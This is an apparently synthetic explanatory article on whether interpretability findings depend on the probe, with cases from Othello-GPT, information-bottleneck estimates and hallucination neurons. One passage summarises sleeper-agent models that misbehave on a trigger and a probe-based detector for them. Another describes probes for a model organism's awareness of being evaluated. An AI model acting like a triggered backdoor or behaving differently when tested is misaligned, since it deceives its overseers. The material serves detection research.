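# Testing whether findings about a neural network's internal computation depend on the probe

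## What does a probe measure, and which claims are built on it?

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input into an output. A probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to those numbers to learn what information they carry. Early studies used probes to look for grammar in translation systems and word representations. Later studies looked for the state of a game board, geography, and signs that a language model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Because a probe has its own training data and some capacity to solve the task unaided, a high score can reflect the network, the probe or both.

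### Activations and where to read them

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single digits. It gives each token a vector, often thousands of numbers long, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer of a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, as

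$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the same activations after the attention step. Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP (a small network inside the layer) transforms each position separately.

Each layer of a transformer adds to a running total instead of replacing it, so the identity of a digit in the question can persist into late layers, where a probe may detect it. Attention also carries information forward, so the last token of a question can hold traces of many earlier tokens. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, tested this in four models by changing one token at a time. Every changed token left a trace at the last position, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence.

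### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out the linear probe in the form still in use. For an activation $h$ with $d$ entries and a property with $D$ possible values, the probe predicts

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has $D$ rows of $d$ weights, and $b$ is a vector of $D$ offsets. Each row yields a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and the softmax function turns the $D$ sums into probabilities. The researcher collects labelled examples and chooses $W$ and $b$ to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probability on the correct label shrinks. The network's weights stay fixed. For a numerical property, the researcher omits the softmax and usually minimises squared error instead of cross-entropy.

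With 4,000 entries and ten possible digits, the probe has 40,010 adjustable numbers. Given few examples, it could fit their labels by accident, and Alain and Bengio warn that measurements from an overfitted probe would be meaningless. Researchers therefore score the probe on held-out data, which played no part in the fitting. Merin groups word problems by template and holds out whole templates, which is a harder test than a random split because the probe is scored on kinds of problem that were absent from the fitting data.

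The held-out score measures how accessible information is to a given family of probes, not the amount of information in the ordinary sense. A layer computes its output from the layer before it, so it cannot contain more information about the input than that layer did. Yet when Alain and Bengio fitted probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error in predicting the image's class fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block. The network had rearranged the information into a form from which a weighted sum could pick out the class. Later theory formalized this kind of accessibility as usable information.

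A low score also depends on the probe, so it may mean that the property is absent or that this kind of probe, with this much data, could not find it.

### Other ways to turn activations into findings

A nonlinear probe places one or more hidden layers between the activation and the prediction. It can find patterns that no weighted sum captures, but it can also do more of the computation itself. A difference-in-means direction requires no iterative fitting. The researcher averages the activations over examples with the property, subtracts the average over examples without it, and scores a new activation by projecting it onto the resulting direction.

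Lenses translate activations into the network's vocabulary. The simplest, the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate activation by the matrix that the network normally applies at the end to rank possible next tokens. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) used this lens on 4,401 arithmetic prompts in LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small open model. The intermediate result of the calculation was the top-ranked token for 63.6% of the prompts, at layers between 16 and 27.

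Sparse autoencoders learn, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for. Some language models answer questions about an activation in plain English. Barez and colleagues caution that such a model may reconstruct the original prompt from the activation and infer its answer from that prompt.

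To intervene on a network is to change its activations while it runs and measure the effect on the output. Patching replaces all or part of an activation with the corresponding values from another prompt, and erasure removes a direction from the activations.

### Estimand, estimator and estimate

The phrase "what the probe found" conflates three things that statisticians name separately. The estimand is the quantity the researcher wants to know, stated without reference to any particular method. The estimator is the whole procedure that turns activations into a measurement: model family, training data, fitting, and choice of layer and score. The estimate is the number this procedure produces.

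Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes probing performance as a function of the probe, the probing dataset, the network and the network's training data. An accuracy of 87.8% therefore depends on all four, though papers often report it as a fact about the network alone.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applied ten linear probes to a single property, a model's awareness of being evaluated. The model was a "model organism", which researchers train to have a known property so that they can test methods of detecting it. Four of the probes were difference-in-means directions: one built from sixteen pairs of prompts, one from four of those pairs, and two from separate single pairs. The other six were trained on reasoning traces that a judge model had labelled. Each probe also required a choice of layer. The ten probes may not all estimate the same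 quantity, because the average difference between test prompts and deployment prompts may differ from whatever predicts a judge's label.

The quantity a method estimates does not always match the claim it is used to support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares the two for several families of methods. Probing is usually used to claim that the network represents a concept, but it estimates whether a linear boundary exists between activations with and without that concept. Patching estimates the causal effect of replacing an activation. A sparse autoencoder finds the factorisation that best reconstructs the activations under a sparsity constraint.

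### Four claims about a + b

In one of Merin's problems, a network has to compute $(a+b)-c$. Maya has 30 stickers, a friend gives her 30 more, she uses 13 on a card, and the network must give the number left. The sum $a+b$ is 60, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Suppose a probe recovers this sum from the activations.

The weakest claim is that $a+b$ is decodable. A researcher shows this by stating a family of probes and reporting a held-out score above chance and above suitable baselines, such as control tasks with random labels. Decodability implies very little about the network. Suppose the activation $h$ holds a copy of each number in directions $u$ and $v$, so that $u \cdot h = a$ and $v \cdot h = b$. Then $(u+v) \cdot h = a+b$, and a linear probe with weights $u+v$ recovers the sum perfectly even if the network never added the two numbers.

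Decodability is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring, where a probe has to flag the right inputs but doesn't have to explain the mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector was a difference-in-means direction built from "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning a random triggered input outscored a random ordinary one more than 99 times in 100.

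To show that the activations hold more than copies of $a$ and $b$, a researcher has to compare the probe's score with the score that copies alone would allow. Merin calls the second score the copy ceiling and measures it by giving the same linear probe only a separate code for each digit. If the activation is a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$, the probe cannot beat that ceiling. The test needs a target that copies cannot predict perfectly. Regression on the full sum has a perfect ceiling, by the algebra above, so Merin instead probes the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 5, which separate copies predict only in part. In Ouro-1.4B, a language model that runs the same layers up to four times, the probe beat the ceiling by 0.21 on addition problems at the first digit of the answer.

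Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, similarly propose calling an internal model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the input would recover it. Researchers have found linear representations of geography inside language models, but simple counts of which words occur together also contain a rough linear map of such facts. Li and colleagues therefore hold that more work is needed to conclude that the networks learned the map.

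Even a clear excess over copies does not establish that the network computed $a+b$, because networks mix their inputs in many ways, and a rich enough mixture makes almost any function of the pair readable. At one position in Qwen2.5-7B, a standard language model, Merin found that four arbitrary functions of two operands were readable at 0.99 to 1.00, as were the operands' sum and difference. Evidence of computation must show that the activations follow the operation. Merin's test changes "gave her B more stickers" to "took B of her stickers", so that the problem needs $a-b$. In Ouro, after removing what copies and the answer's digit explained, $a+b$ accounted for 0.006 of the remaining variance on addition problems and $a-b$ for 0.004. On subtraction problems the shares were 0.001 and 0.008. The combination the problem needed had the larger share both times, by 0.0045 on average. That difference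 is a little under two thirds of the needed combination's average share, above the threshold of 0.30 set on synthetic mixtures. The signal is still under 1% of the remaining variance, and the result comes from one model.

The result could also arise if the network reached the answer, $a+b-c$, by another route and then added $c$ back, which gives $a+b$. No choice of probe label can distinguish this from a network that forms the sum and then subtracts $c$. Evidence from a position before $c$ appears could distinguish them, but Merin's test was inconclusive at the end of the sentence that gives $b$.

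Testing whether the network uses $a+b$ requires an intervention. A researcher replaces the part of the activation that encodes $a+b$ with the corresponding part from another problem, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the output changes as expected for the new sum. This test also needs care, because the replaced part may carry some information about $a$ or $b$. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) separated the effects of the operands and the result by choosing pairs of problems with different operands and the same result. In such pairs, a component that carries operands should still affect the prediction, whereas one that carries the result should lose most of its effect. The MLPs in the middle and late layers at the last token lost most of their effect.

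In Ouro, the replacement changed the answer in about 4% of pairs, against 0.3% for a random direction, and Merin leaves open whether the model uses the value. Qwen2.5-7B provides a clearer example, in which a value can be read at two tokens but affects the answer at only one. The prompts ask for the capital of the country where a given city lies, without naming the country. A simple readout recovers the country at the last token with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing the entire activation there did not change the answer at any layer tested, up to layer 20. At the city's own token, replacing only the part that encodes the country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs.

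The four claims do not quite form a ladder, because a network could use $a+b$ in a form that no linear probe can read.

### What independence from the estimator means

A finding is independent of the estimator if it still holds with another defensible estimator of the same quantity. An estimator is not defensible if it has no chance of success, such as a probe with too few examples to detect the property even where it is known to be present, but an estimator can't be excluded merely because its result is inconvenient.

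The definition allows methods to return different numbers. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, and a Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit one can read 20 and 68 in the same room. Belinkov notes a few studies in which more complex probes scored higher than simple ones but ranked the representations in the same order. A conclusion that one layer makes grammar more accessible than another would still hold despite the difference in accuracy. Belinkov adds that the ranking may flip when it is based on selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the original task minus its accuracy on a control task. Whether such a flip refutes the conclusion depends on which quantity the researcher meant to estimate.

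That can be hard to settle, because a choice that looks like a detail of method may change the estimand. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) makes this point about baselines. How much the activations add to knowledge of $a$ and $b$ is a different question from how much they add to knowledge of $a$, $b$, $c$ and the answer, so different results would not contradict each other.

Probes and interventions can give different results for the same reason. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the weight that a probe gave to a sparse-autoencoder direction with the effect of pushing the network along that direction. The median effect was about 3% to 5% of the weight. This gap is not alarming, because the weight describes how the direction predicts the outcome, while the push measures how the direction affects it. The result is evidence against reading the weight as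 a causal effect, but it does not weaken the claim of decodability.

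## Does the finding change when only the estimator changes?

Researchers have several times applied a different estimator to a network that others had already analysed and reached a different conclusion. In the cases below, the change can be traced to a particular choice. Most of these cases became known because the results disagreed, so they are a poor guide to how often the estimator matters. They are more useful for showing which choices matter and how much of the original conclusion still held.

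### How Othello-GPT represents the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received neither the rules nor any picture of the board. On held-out games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

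Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. A linear probe got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% it got wrong on a copy of the network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer, against about 26% with random weights. They concluded that the network held a nonlinear representation of the board.

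In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same weights but changed the labels, marking each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the best accuracy they report at any layer.

| Probe | Black / white / empty | Mine / yours / empty |
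|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75.0% | 99.6% |
| Nonlinear | 98.7% | not reported |

Reading down the first column, the target stays fixed and the probe changes. Reading along the first row, the probe stays fixed and the target changes. Either change is enough to take accuracy from about 75% to almost 100%, and a little algebra explains why. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc of mine and $-1$ for one of yours, and let $s$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The colour of the disc, with $+1$ for black, is then

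$$c = s \cdot m$$

Suppose the activation holds $s$ and $m$ in separate directions. A linear probe can then compute only a score of the form $\alpha s + \beta m + \gamma$. The disc is black when $s$ and $m$ are both $+1$ or both $-1$, and the scores for these two cases average $\gamma$. The scores for the two white cases also average $\gamma$, so no threshold can separate the black cases from the white ones. A probe with a hidden layer can separate them because it can combine $s$ and $m$ nonlinearly.

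The 75% fits this account too. Roughly half the squares are empty on average, and Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the network's first attention step. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 75%.

So the nonlinear probe identified the colours correctly, but it did part of the computation itself. Linearity is a relation between a set of activations and a set of labels, though the first study had treated it as a property of the network. Nanda and colleagues give the example of an imaginary neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. It encodes distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly, and in a network that computes gravitational force, squared distance may be the more natural quantity. Another reason they thought "mine" and "yours" suited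 Othello-GPT is that some of its attention heads attend only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even positions as the turn changes.

The larger conclusion, that the network uses a representation of the board, still held. Li and colleagues had adjusted the activations by gradient descent until their nonlinear probe decoded a board with one disc flipped. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the adjustment. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors, against 2.72, by adding the direction their linear probe had found to the activations. They present their result as adding to the earlier one, not contradicting it.

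Later work retained the linear interpretation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe predicts the relative labels with 90.8% to 99.5% accuracy, depending on the layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) evaluated seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and used an unsupervised method to match their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. Because that study changed the networks as well as the estimator, it shows that the finding generalises but is less direct evidence about the original measurement. A separate question, about baselines, is how much of this accuracy a probe could reach from the move list alone.

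### Whether networks compress their inputs during training

Both estimators found something in Othello-GPT, but in a dispute that began in 2017, the quantity researchers thought they were tracking could not have changed.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks of up to seven layers to sort patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes. There are 4,096 such patterns. Throughout training, they estimated the mutual information $I(X;T)$ between the input $X$ and a layer's activations $T$, which measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the input. They reported a short phase in which the layers gained information about the labels, followed by a much longer phase, compression, in which the layers lost information about the input. They believed compression was largely responsible for the absence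 of overfitting in deep learning.

Mutual information between continuous variables is hard to estimate, so they sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 and treated outputs in the same bin as identical. In a network without randomness, each input always lands in the same combination of bins. The estimate therefore reduces to the entropy of the binned activations:

$$I(X;\mathrm{Bin}(T)) = H(\mathrm{Bin}(T))$$

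If all 4,096 equally likely inputs land in different combinations, the estimate is $\ln 4096$, or about 8.3 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). If training moves half the inputs into one combination and half into another, the estimate falls to $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 nats.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) compared the binned estimate with the true value. These networks used tanh, an activation function that always increases with its input. With almost any weights, different inputs therefore produce different activations, even if the differences are tiny. Because the activations identify the input exactly, $I(X;T)$ stays at 8.3 nats throughout training. For continuous inputs it is infinite. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the binned estimate on the 2017 network with smaller and smaller bins,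 the curves converged to 8.3, so the falls and rises with larger bins were estimation error.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose mutual information partly because it does not change when the activations undergo an invertible transformation. The binned estimate lacks this property. Halving every activation is invertible, but it can lower the estimate by moving outputs into the same bin. They did recognise in their theoretical discussion that information measures cannot capture the structure of a deterministic function without some noise.

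Saxe and colleagues had raised a different objection in 2018. According to *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022), they argued that the shape of the curves came from the saturation of tanh and did not appear with ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive values unchanged. Saturation affects a binned estimate because many different inputs produce outputs close to −1 or 1, which fall into the end bins. Switching from tanh to ReLU changes the network as well as the measurement, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the estimator. The original authors also disputed how Saxe and colleagues had estimated information. The 2022 paper's variational estimate again showed both phases.

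Goldfeld and colleagues rejected the earlier estimate and also added a little Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, which makes mutual information finite and able to vary. The noise barely affected performance. An image classifier averaged 50 errors on its validation set without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1. In these noisy networks, information about the input sometimes fell during training, and its changes followed the clustering of inputs from the same class. Inputs also clustered in networks without noise, and the binned estimate measured that clustering.

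The 2017 paper therefore reported a real effect but misnamed it. Its explanation of why networks generalise is more doubtful, because Goldfeld and colleagues also report evidence that compression and generalisation may not be causally related.

### Which sentence encoder holds the most grammar

Researchers often use probes to compare networks. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020) tested how far such comparisons depend on the classifier and its training data. The researchers compared seven sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector. The encoders ranged from a plain average of word vectors to BERT, a transformer language model. Nine English tasks tested whether a classifier could recover properties such as sentence length, whether the subject was singular or plural, or whether two words had been swapped. The researchers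 ran each task with four classifiers (logistic regression, a small neural network, a random forest and Naive Bayes) and six training-set sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 examples.

For every pair of settings, they correlated the seven encoders' scores, where 1 means the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Scores from logistic regression, a linear probe, correlated most closely with those from the small neural network, averaging 0.79 across training sizes. Both sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.64 with those from the random forest. Naive Bayes scores had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.32 with those from the other three, and in the worst combinations the correlations with two of them were slightly negative. A researcher who used Naive Bayes could have recommended a different encoder from one who used logistic regression on the same vectors.

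Training-set size affected the results even when the classifier stayed the same. For logistic regression, the average correlation between results at two sizes was 0.81 and the lowest was 0.50. Results were least stable across classifiers at the smallest and largest sizes, 2,000 and 100,000 examples, and 100,000 was the default in SentEval, the standard toolkit. Both small and large training sets can be defended, since a classifier can miss information with too few examples and learn the task by itself with many.

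These correlations are rough because each is computed from seven encoders. Eger and colleagues also counted any correlation with a p-value above 0.2 as zero, which lowers the averages where the true relation is weak but positive. Naive Bayes probably did poorly because it assumes that the entries of a vector are independent once the label is known. They also didn't tune it, but did tune the other three.

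To find a setting for further work, they looked for a "region of stability". For each task, they found the ranking of encoders with the most support across all 24 combinations of classifier and number of examples. They then scored each combination by how closely its own rankings matched these, with a maximum of 9 over the nine tasks. Logistic regression with 10,000 examples scored highest (7.6), but several others were close, including the random forest with 100,000 examples (7.2) and the small neural network with 20,000 (7.0).

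Eger and colleagues warn against mistaking this for a "region of truth". The procedure favours settings whose results agree with those of the other settings the researchers chose to include. Two similar classifiers tend to produce similar results, so adding a third of the same kind would move the region towards them without any new evidence about the encoders. When Eger and colleagues applied logistic regression with about 10,000 examples to Turkish, Russian and Georgian, the results mostly had little or no correlation with those for English. The languages may differ, but they accept that the result also challenges the region they had identified.

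The strong agreement between logistic regression and the neural network fits Belinkov's observation that simple and complex probes can rank representations similarly. However, this agreement does not extend to every reasonable classifier.

### Which neurons predict a hallucination

An estimator has to meet a higher standard to support a claim about location than to support a ranking. Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that a tiny fraction of a language model's neurons, which they called H-neurons, both predict and influence hallucination, the production of false or unsupported statements. In the preprint *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) applied an adapted version of the method to two other models, Gemma 3 4B and the medical model MedGemma 4B. Each has 348,160 neurons of the relevant kind.

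The method fits a logistic regression to measures of every neuron's contribution, with an L1 penalty (on the sum of the absolute weights) that drives most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with non-zero weights are the H-neurons. In Gemma, the procedure selected nine neurons on TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions), eight on BioASQ (biomedical questions) and four on NQ-Open (questions from web searches). On held-out questions, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.811, 0.974 and 0.628, respectively.

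The trouble comes from correlated neurons. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the probe needs a total weight $w$ on their shared signal. For positive weights $w_1 + w_2 = w$, the L1 penalty is

$$|w_1| + |w_2| = w$$

however the fit divides the weight. It can put everything on the first neuron, everything on the second, or half on each, and the penalty gives no reason to prefer one. An L2 penalty charges $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ instead, which is smallest when the two share the weight equally. When the correlation is strong but imperfect, small accidents in the training data can decide which neuron the L1 probe keeps.

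Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with some neuron outside the selection. When they refitted the probe on resampled training data, the average overlap between selections was between 0.45 and 0.69, measured as the share of neurons in either selection that were in both. With the model and questions unchanged, switching from the L1 to the L2 penalty and taking the same number of top-ranked neurons recovered only 10% of the original selection on TriviaQA, 25% on BioASQ and none on NQ-Open.

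The claim that the activations predict hallucination held up much better. A probe trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open. The probe trained on NQ-Open reached 0.809 on BioASQ, even though probes fitted separately to NQ-Open and BioASQ had selected no neurons in common. Signal about hallucination seems to be spread over groups of neurons, and different neurons in a group can serve as the readout. The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections did share four neurons, far more than expected by chance if every neuron were equally likely to be selected, but this overlap doesn't show whether those neurons are special or just convenient representatives of their groups.

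The evidence that the selected neurons influence hallucination is weaker than the preprint's wording suggests. Suppressing the nine TriviaQA neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers appears to have lowered it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. The significance test compared suppressing the selected neurons with no intervention, not with suppressing random neurons. The preprint also states that its detection results exceed the original ones, but it compares gaps in AUROC with gaps in accuracy, which are on different scales.

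### A phase transition that came from the measuring procedure

The final case is *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher. It studies what happens when a language model repeatedly receives its own output. The study involves no activations and does not claim to be an interpretability result, but it is relevant here because Vera Zúñiga spent four months attributing a precise and repeatable measurement to language models before tracing it to the apparatus.

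The model goes round a ring of tokens repeatedly, replacing each token in turn based on only a few of its neighbours. To measure how disturbances spread, Vera Zúñiga ran two rings that differed in one token and gave both the same random numbers, so any later difference between them must come from that token. When the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, fell below about 0.44, the differences died out. The change was sharp, and its exponents matched those of directed percolation, a standard physics model of activity that either spreads or dies out.

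The rings froze because Pythia-410m, a small open model, tended to predict a newline when given only two neighbouring tokens, and then to predict more newlines. At a temperature of 0.02, 81 of 96 positions held the newline token. Placing a single beginning-of-text token before the context cut the share of the most common token from 74.4% to 24.1% without changing the model's weights. Widening the window from two tokens to three also largely removed the effect. In ordinary text generation, where the model never replaces earlier tokens, a disturbance never died out in 32 trials on each of three models.

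Vera Zúñiga attributes the transition to the probe, which is slightly too simple because GPT-2 medium did not freeze in the same setup. Freezing required both a model that strongly favoured one token and a procedure that kept feeding that token back. The evidence does rule out the transition being a general property of language models.

The author varied the procedure with the model fixed, then the model with the procedure fixed, to see which readings changed. One reading that ranked the models fairly consistently was the share of the ring that the most common token occupies once the ring has settled. Across ten models and six versions of the procedure, the rankings by this share had an average correlation of about 0.75. The growth rate of disturbances did not rank the models consistently, even from one random seed to another, but it did track changes in a single model during training. In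 Pythia-410m it rose from −0.02 at step 256 to +0.19 at step 1,000, and the order of the training checkpoints stayed the same when the author changed how the two rings shared their randomness.

The preprint also records four retracted verdicts with more ordinary causes. In one, the author had calibrated the estimator on rings of 512 positions over 200 rounds, then used it on rings of 96 positions over 40 rounds. In another, all the runs in a batch shared the same random update order, which made the error bars about eight times too small and reversed the result. Tests on systems with known answers exposed all four errors, which review had missed.

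### Which choices matter most

The first thing to check is whether the target is defined the same way in both studies. In Othello-GPT, relabelling the discs made the difference between linear and nonlinear probes almost irrelevant. Differences in labelling rules can distort a comparison in a similar way and be harder to notice. For example, two studies call their target hallucination, but Gao and colleagues labelled individual tokens, while Cavus and colleagues later kept only questions for which all ten of the model's sampled answers were correct or none were. Cavus and colleagues suspect that their stricter labels partly explain why their interventions had smaller effects.

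The next settings to test are those that determine which differences count. Bin width determined whether two activations were treated as the same, and the penalty determined which of several interchangeable neurons received a weight. Both settings are easy to overlook because neither appears in the statement of the finding. Testing them can take little work. Goldfeld and colleagues shrank the bins, and switching from an L1 to an L2 penalty takes one extra fit.

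The amount of training data and chance variation in fitting can matter as much as the choice between two reasonable classifiers. On NQ-Open, two runs of the hallucination probe on the same model gave AUROCs of 0.628 and 0.702. Gemma and MedGemma differed by only 0.016 on that dataset, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about which model's activations are more informative.

The conclusion also depends on the choice of score. When the NQ-Open probe classified BioASQ answers, its AUROC was 0.809, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was only 0.540, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The probe ranked the answers fairly well, but its threshold did not work for the new questions. The result is therefore evidence that the signal transfers, even though the probe is not a working detector on BioASQ.

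A finding can also stay the same when the score changes. Nanda and colleagues noticed that, in the second half of a game, Othello-GPT often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where their probe first read the whole board correctly. Requiring a perfect board might have caused this, so they relaxed the criterion to 90% of the squares, and then to just the squares that make each move legal. The legal moves still often came first. But all three versions used the same linear probe, so none would have detected a board that the network encodes in some other way at those early layers.

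## What quantity should competing estimators agree on?

Two probes that return different numbers contradict each other only if they estimate the same quantity. In that case, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and more data or better fitting should bring them together. Probes that estimate different quantities can both be right, and more data will only make the difference between their results clearer. To tell which case applies, a researcher needs a definition of the quantity that doesn't depend on how a particular probe turned out.

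### Mutual information and the bound a probe gives

Mutual information is an obvious candidate because its definition mentions no probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed it as the goal of probing. For a property $T$ and a representation $R$, it is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the average uncertainty about the property before anyone sees the activation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A property with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with sixteen has 4 bits.

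Researchers cannot compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, because they don't know the true probability of each label given each activation. A probe $q$ supplies its own probabilities instead. Its cross-entropy is the average of $-\log_2 q(t \mid r)$ over examples, and it exceeds the true uncertainty by a fixed kind of error:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid r)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid r)\big)\right]$$

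The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

For English part-of-speech tags, Pimentel and colleagues estimated a label entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on a multilingual version of BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the mutual information is at least 3.38 bits, apart from sampling error. If another probe on the same activations had a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits, its lower bound would be 3.11 bits, which is compatible with the first bound but less informative.

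Pimentel and colleagues therefore advised researchers to choose the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. Probes are scored by cross-entropy on held-out data, so a large probe that overfits gains nothing from its size. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks with randomly chosen settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also rejected the worry that a strong probe might learn the task itself instead of finding structure in the representation, because the two are the same thing when estimating mutual information.

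### The data-processing inequality

A function can discard information about a property but cannot add any. For any function $c$,

$$I(T;c(R)) \le I(T;R)$$

Every layer is a function of the input, so no layer holds more information about a property than the input does. If different inputs always produce different activations, the layer holds exactly as much, because the input could in principle be recovered from the activations. Pimentel and colleagues proved this equality for BERT, assuming that no two words in context receive identical activations. They consider the assumption mild because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, although they set aside the limited precision of real computers. Goldfeld and colleagues used a similar fact about tanh networks in the dispute over compression.

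If the estimand is mutual information, the comparison between layers is settled before anyone trains a probe, because all layers that keep different inputs apart contain the same information about the property being probed. This is true even if the network's weights are random. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about language but nothing about the representation.

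The inequality does help identify errors. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one vector regardless of context. If different words never produce the same BERT activation, the activation determines the word, so it cannot hold less information than the word's fixed vector. Yet the estimates showed BERT holding less information than fastText in six of eleven languages. In Turkish, the estimated remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. The true mutual information values cannot have that ordering. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning the relevant functions from a limited training set.

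The same two numbers can be a sound answer to another question, namely which representation let this sort of probe predict Turkish tags better after training on about 38,000 words. That would matter to an engineer who has to build a tagger from that much data.

### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues recognised that many researchers really want to know how easily a probe can extract information, but they left it to others to define ease of extraction. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offered a definition. Its opening example is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the plan it describes, although a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from it. The paper therefore defines usable information relative to a specified reader.

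Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest expected loss that any of its members can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[r](t)\right]$$

Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid \varnothing)$ be the lowest loss when the predictors receive no activation. Usable information is the difference:

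$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

The definition requires that every predictor's output also be available without the input, so an activation can never make the family's best prediction worse. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If it contains linear functions that predict the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance, usable information equals the $R^2$ of linear regression, scaled by the variance of the target. The usual scores of linear probes on numerical properties therefore fit the same definition.

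Computation can increase usable information. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the plan it describes, but it lets a reader of ordinary text learn the plan. A network can likewise make information accessible to a linear probe, so a later layer can contain more or less usable information than an earlier one.

The quantity being estimated depends on the probe family. Two laboratories that fit logistic regressions with different software are estimating the same quantity, and their results should converge as their data grow, but a laboratory that uses a neural network is estimating a different quantity. If the neural network can reproduce any logistic regression and both families can match the overall label frequencies, the usable information for the neural network family cannot be lower. A neural probe that obtains fewer held-out bits than the logistic one therefore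 suggests poor fitting or too little data.

### A worked example with two bits

Suppose a layer holds two independent fair bits, $u$ and $v$, in separate coordinates. The target is $t = u \oplus v$, the exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The target has 1 bit of entropy, and $u$ and $v$ together determine it, so the mutual information between the layer and $t$ is 1 bit. Neither bit alone is informative about $t$, because $t$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever that bit's value.

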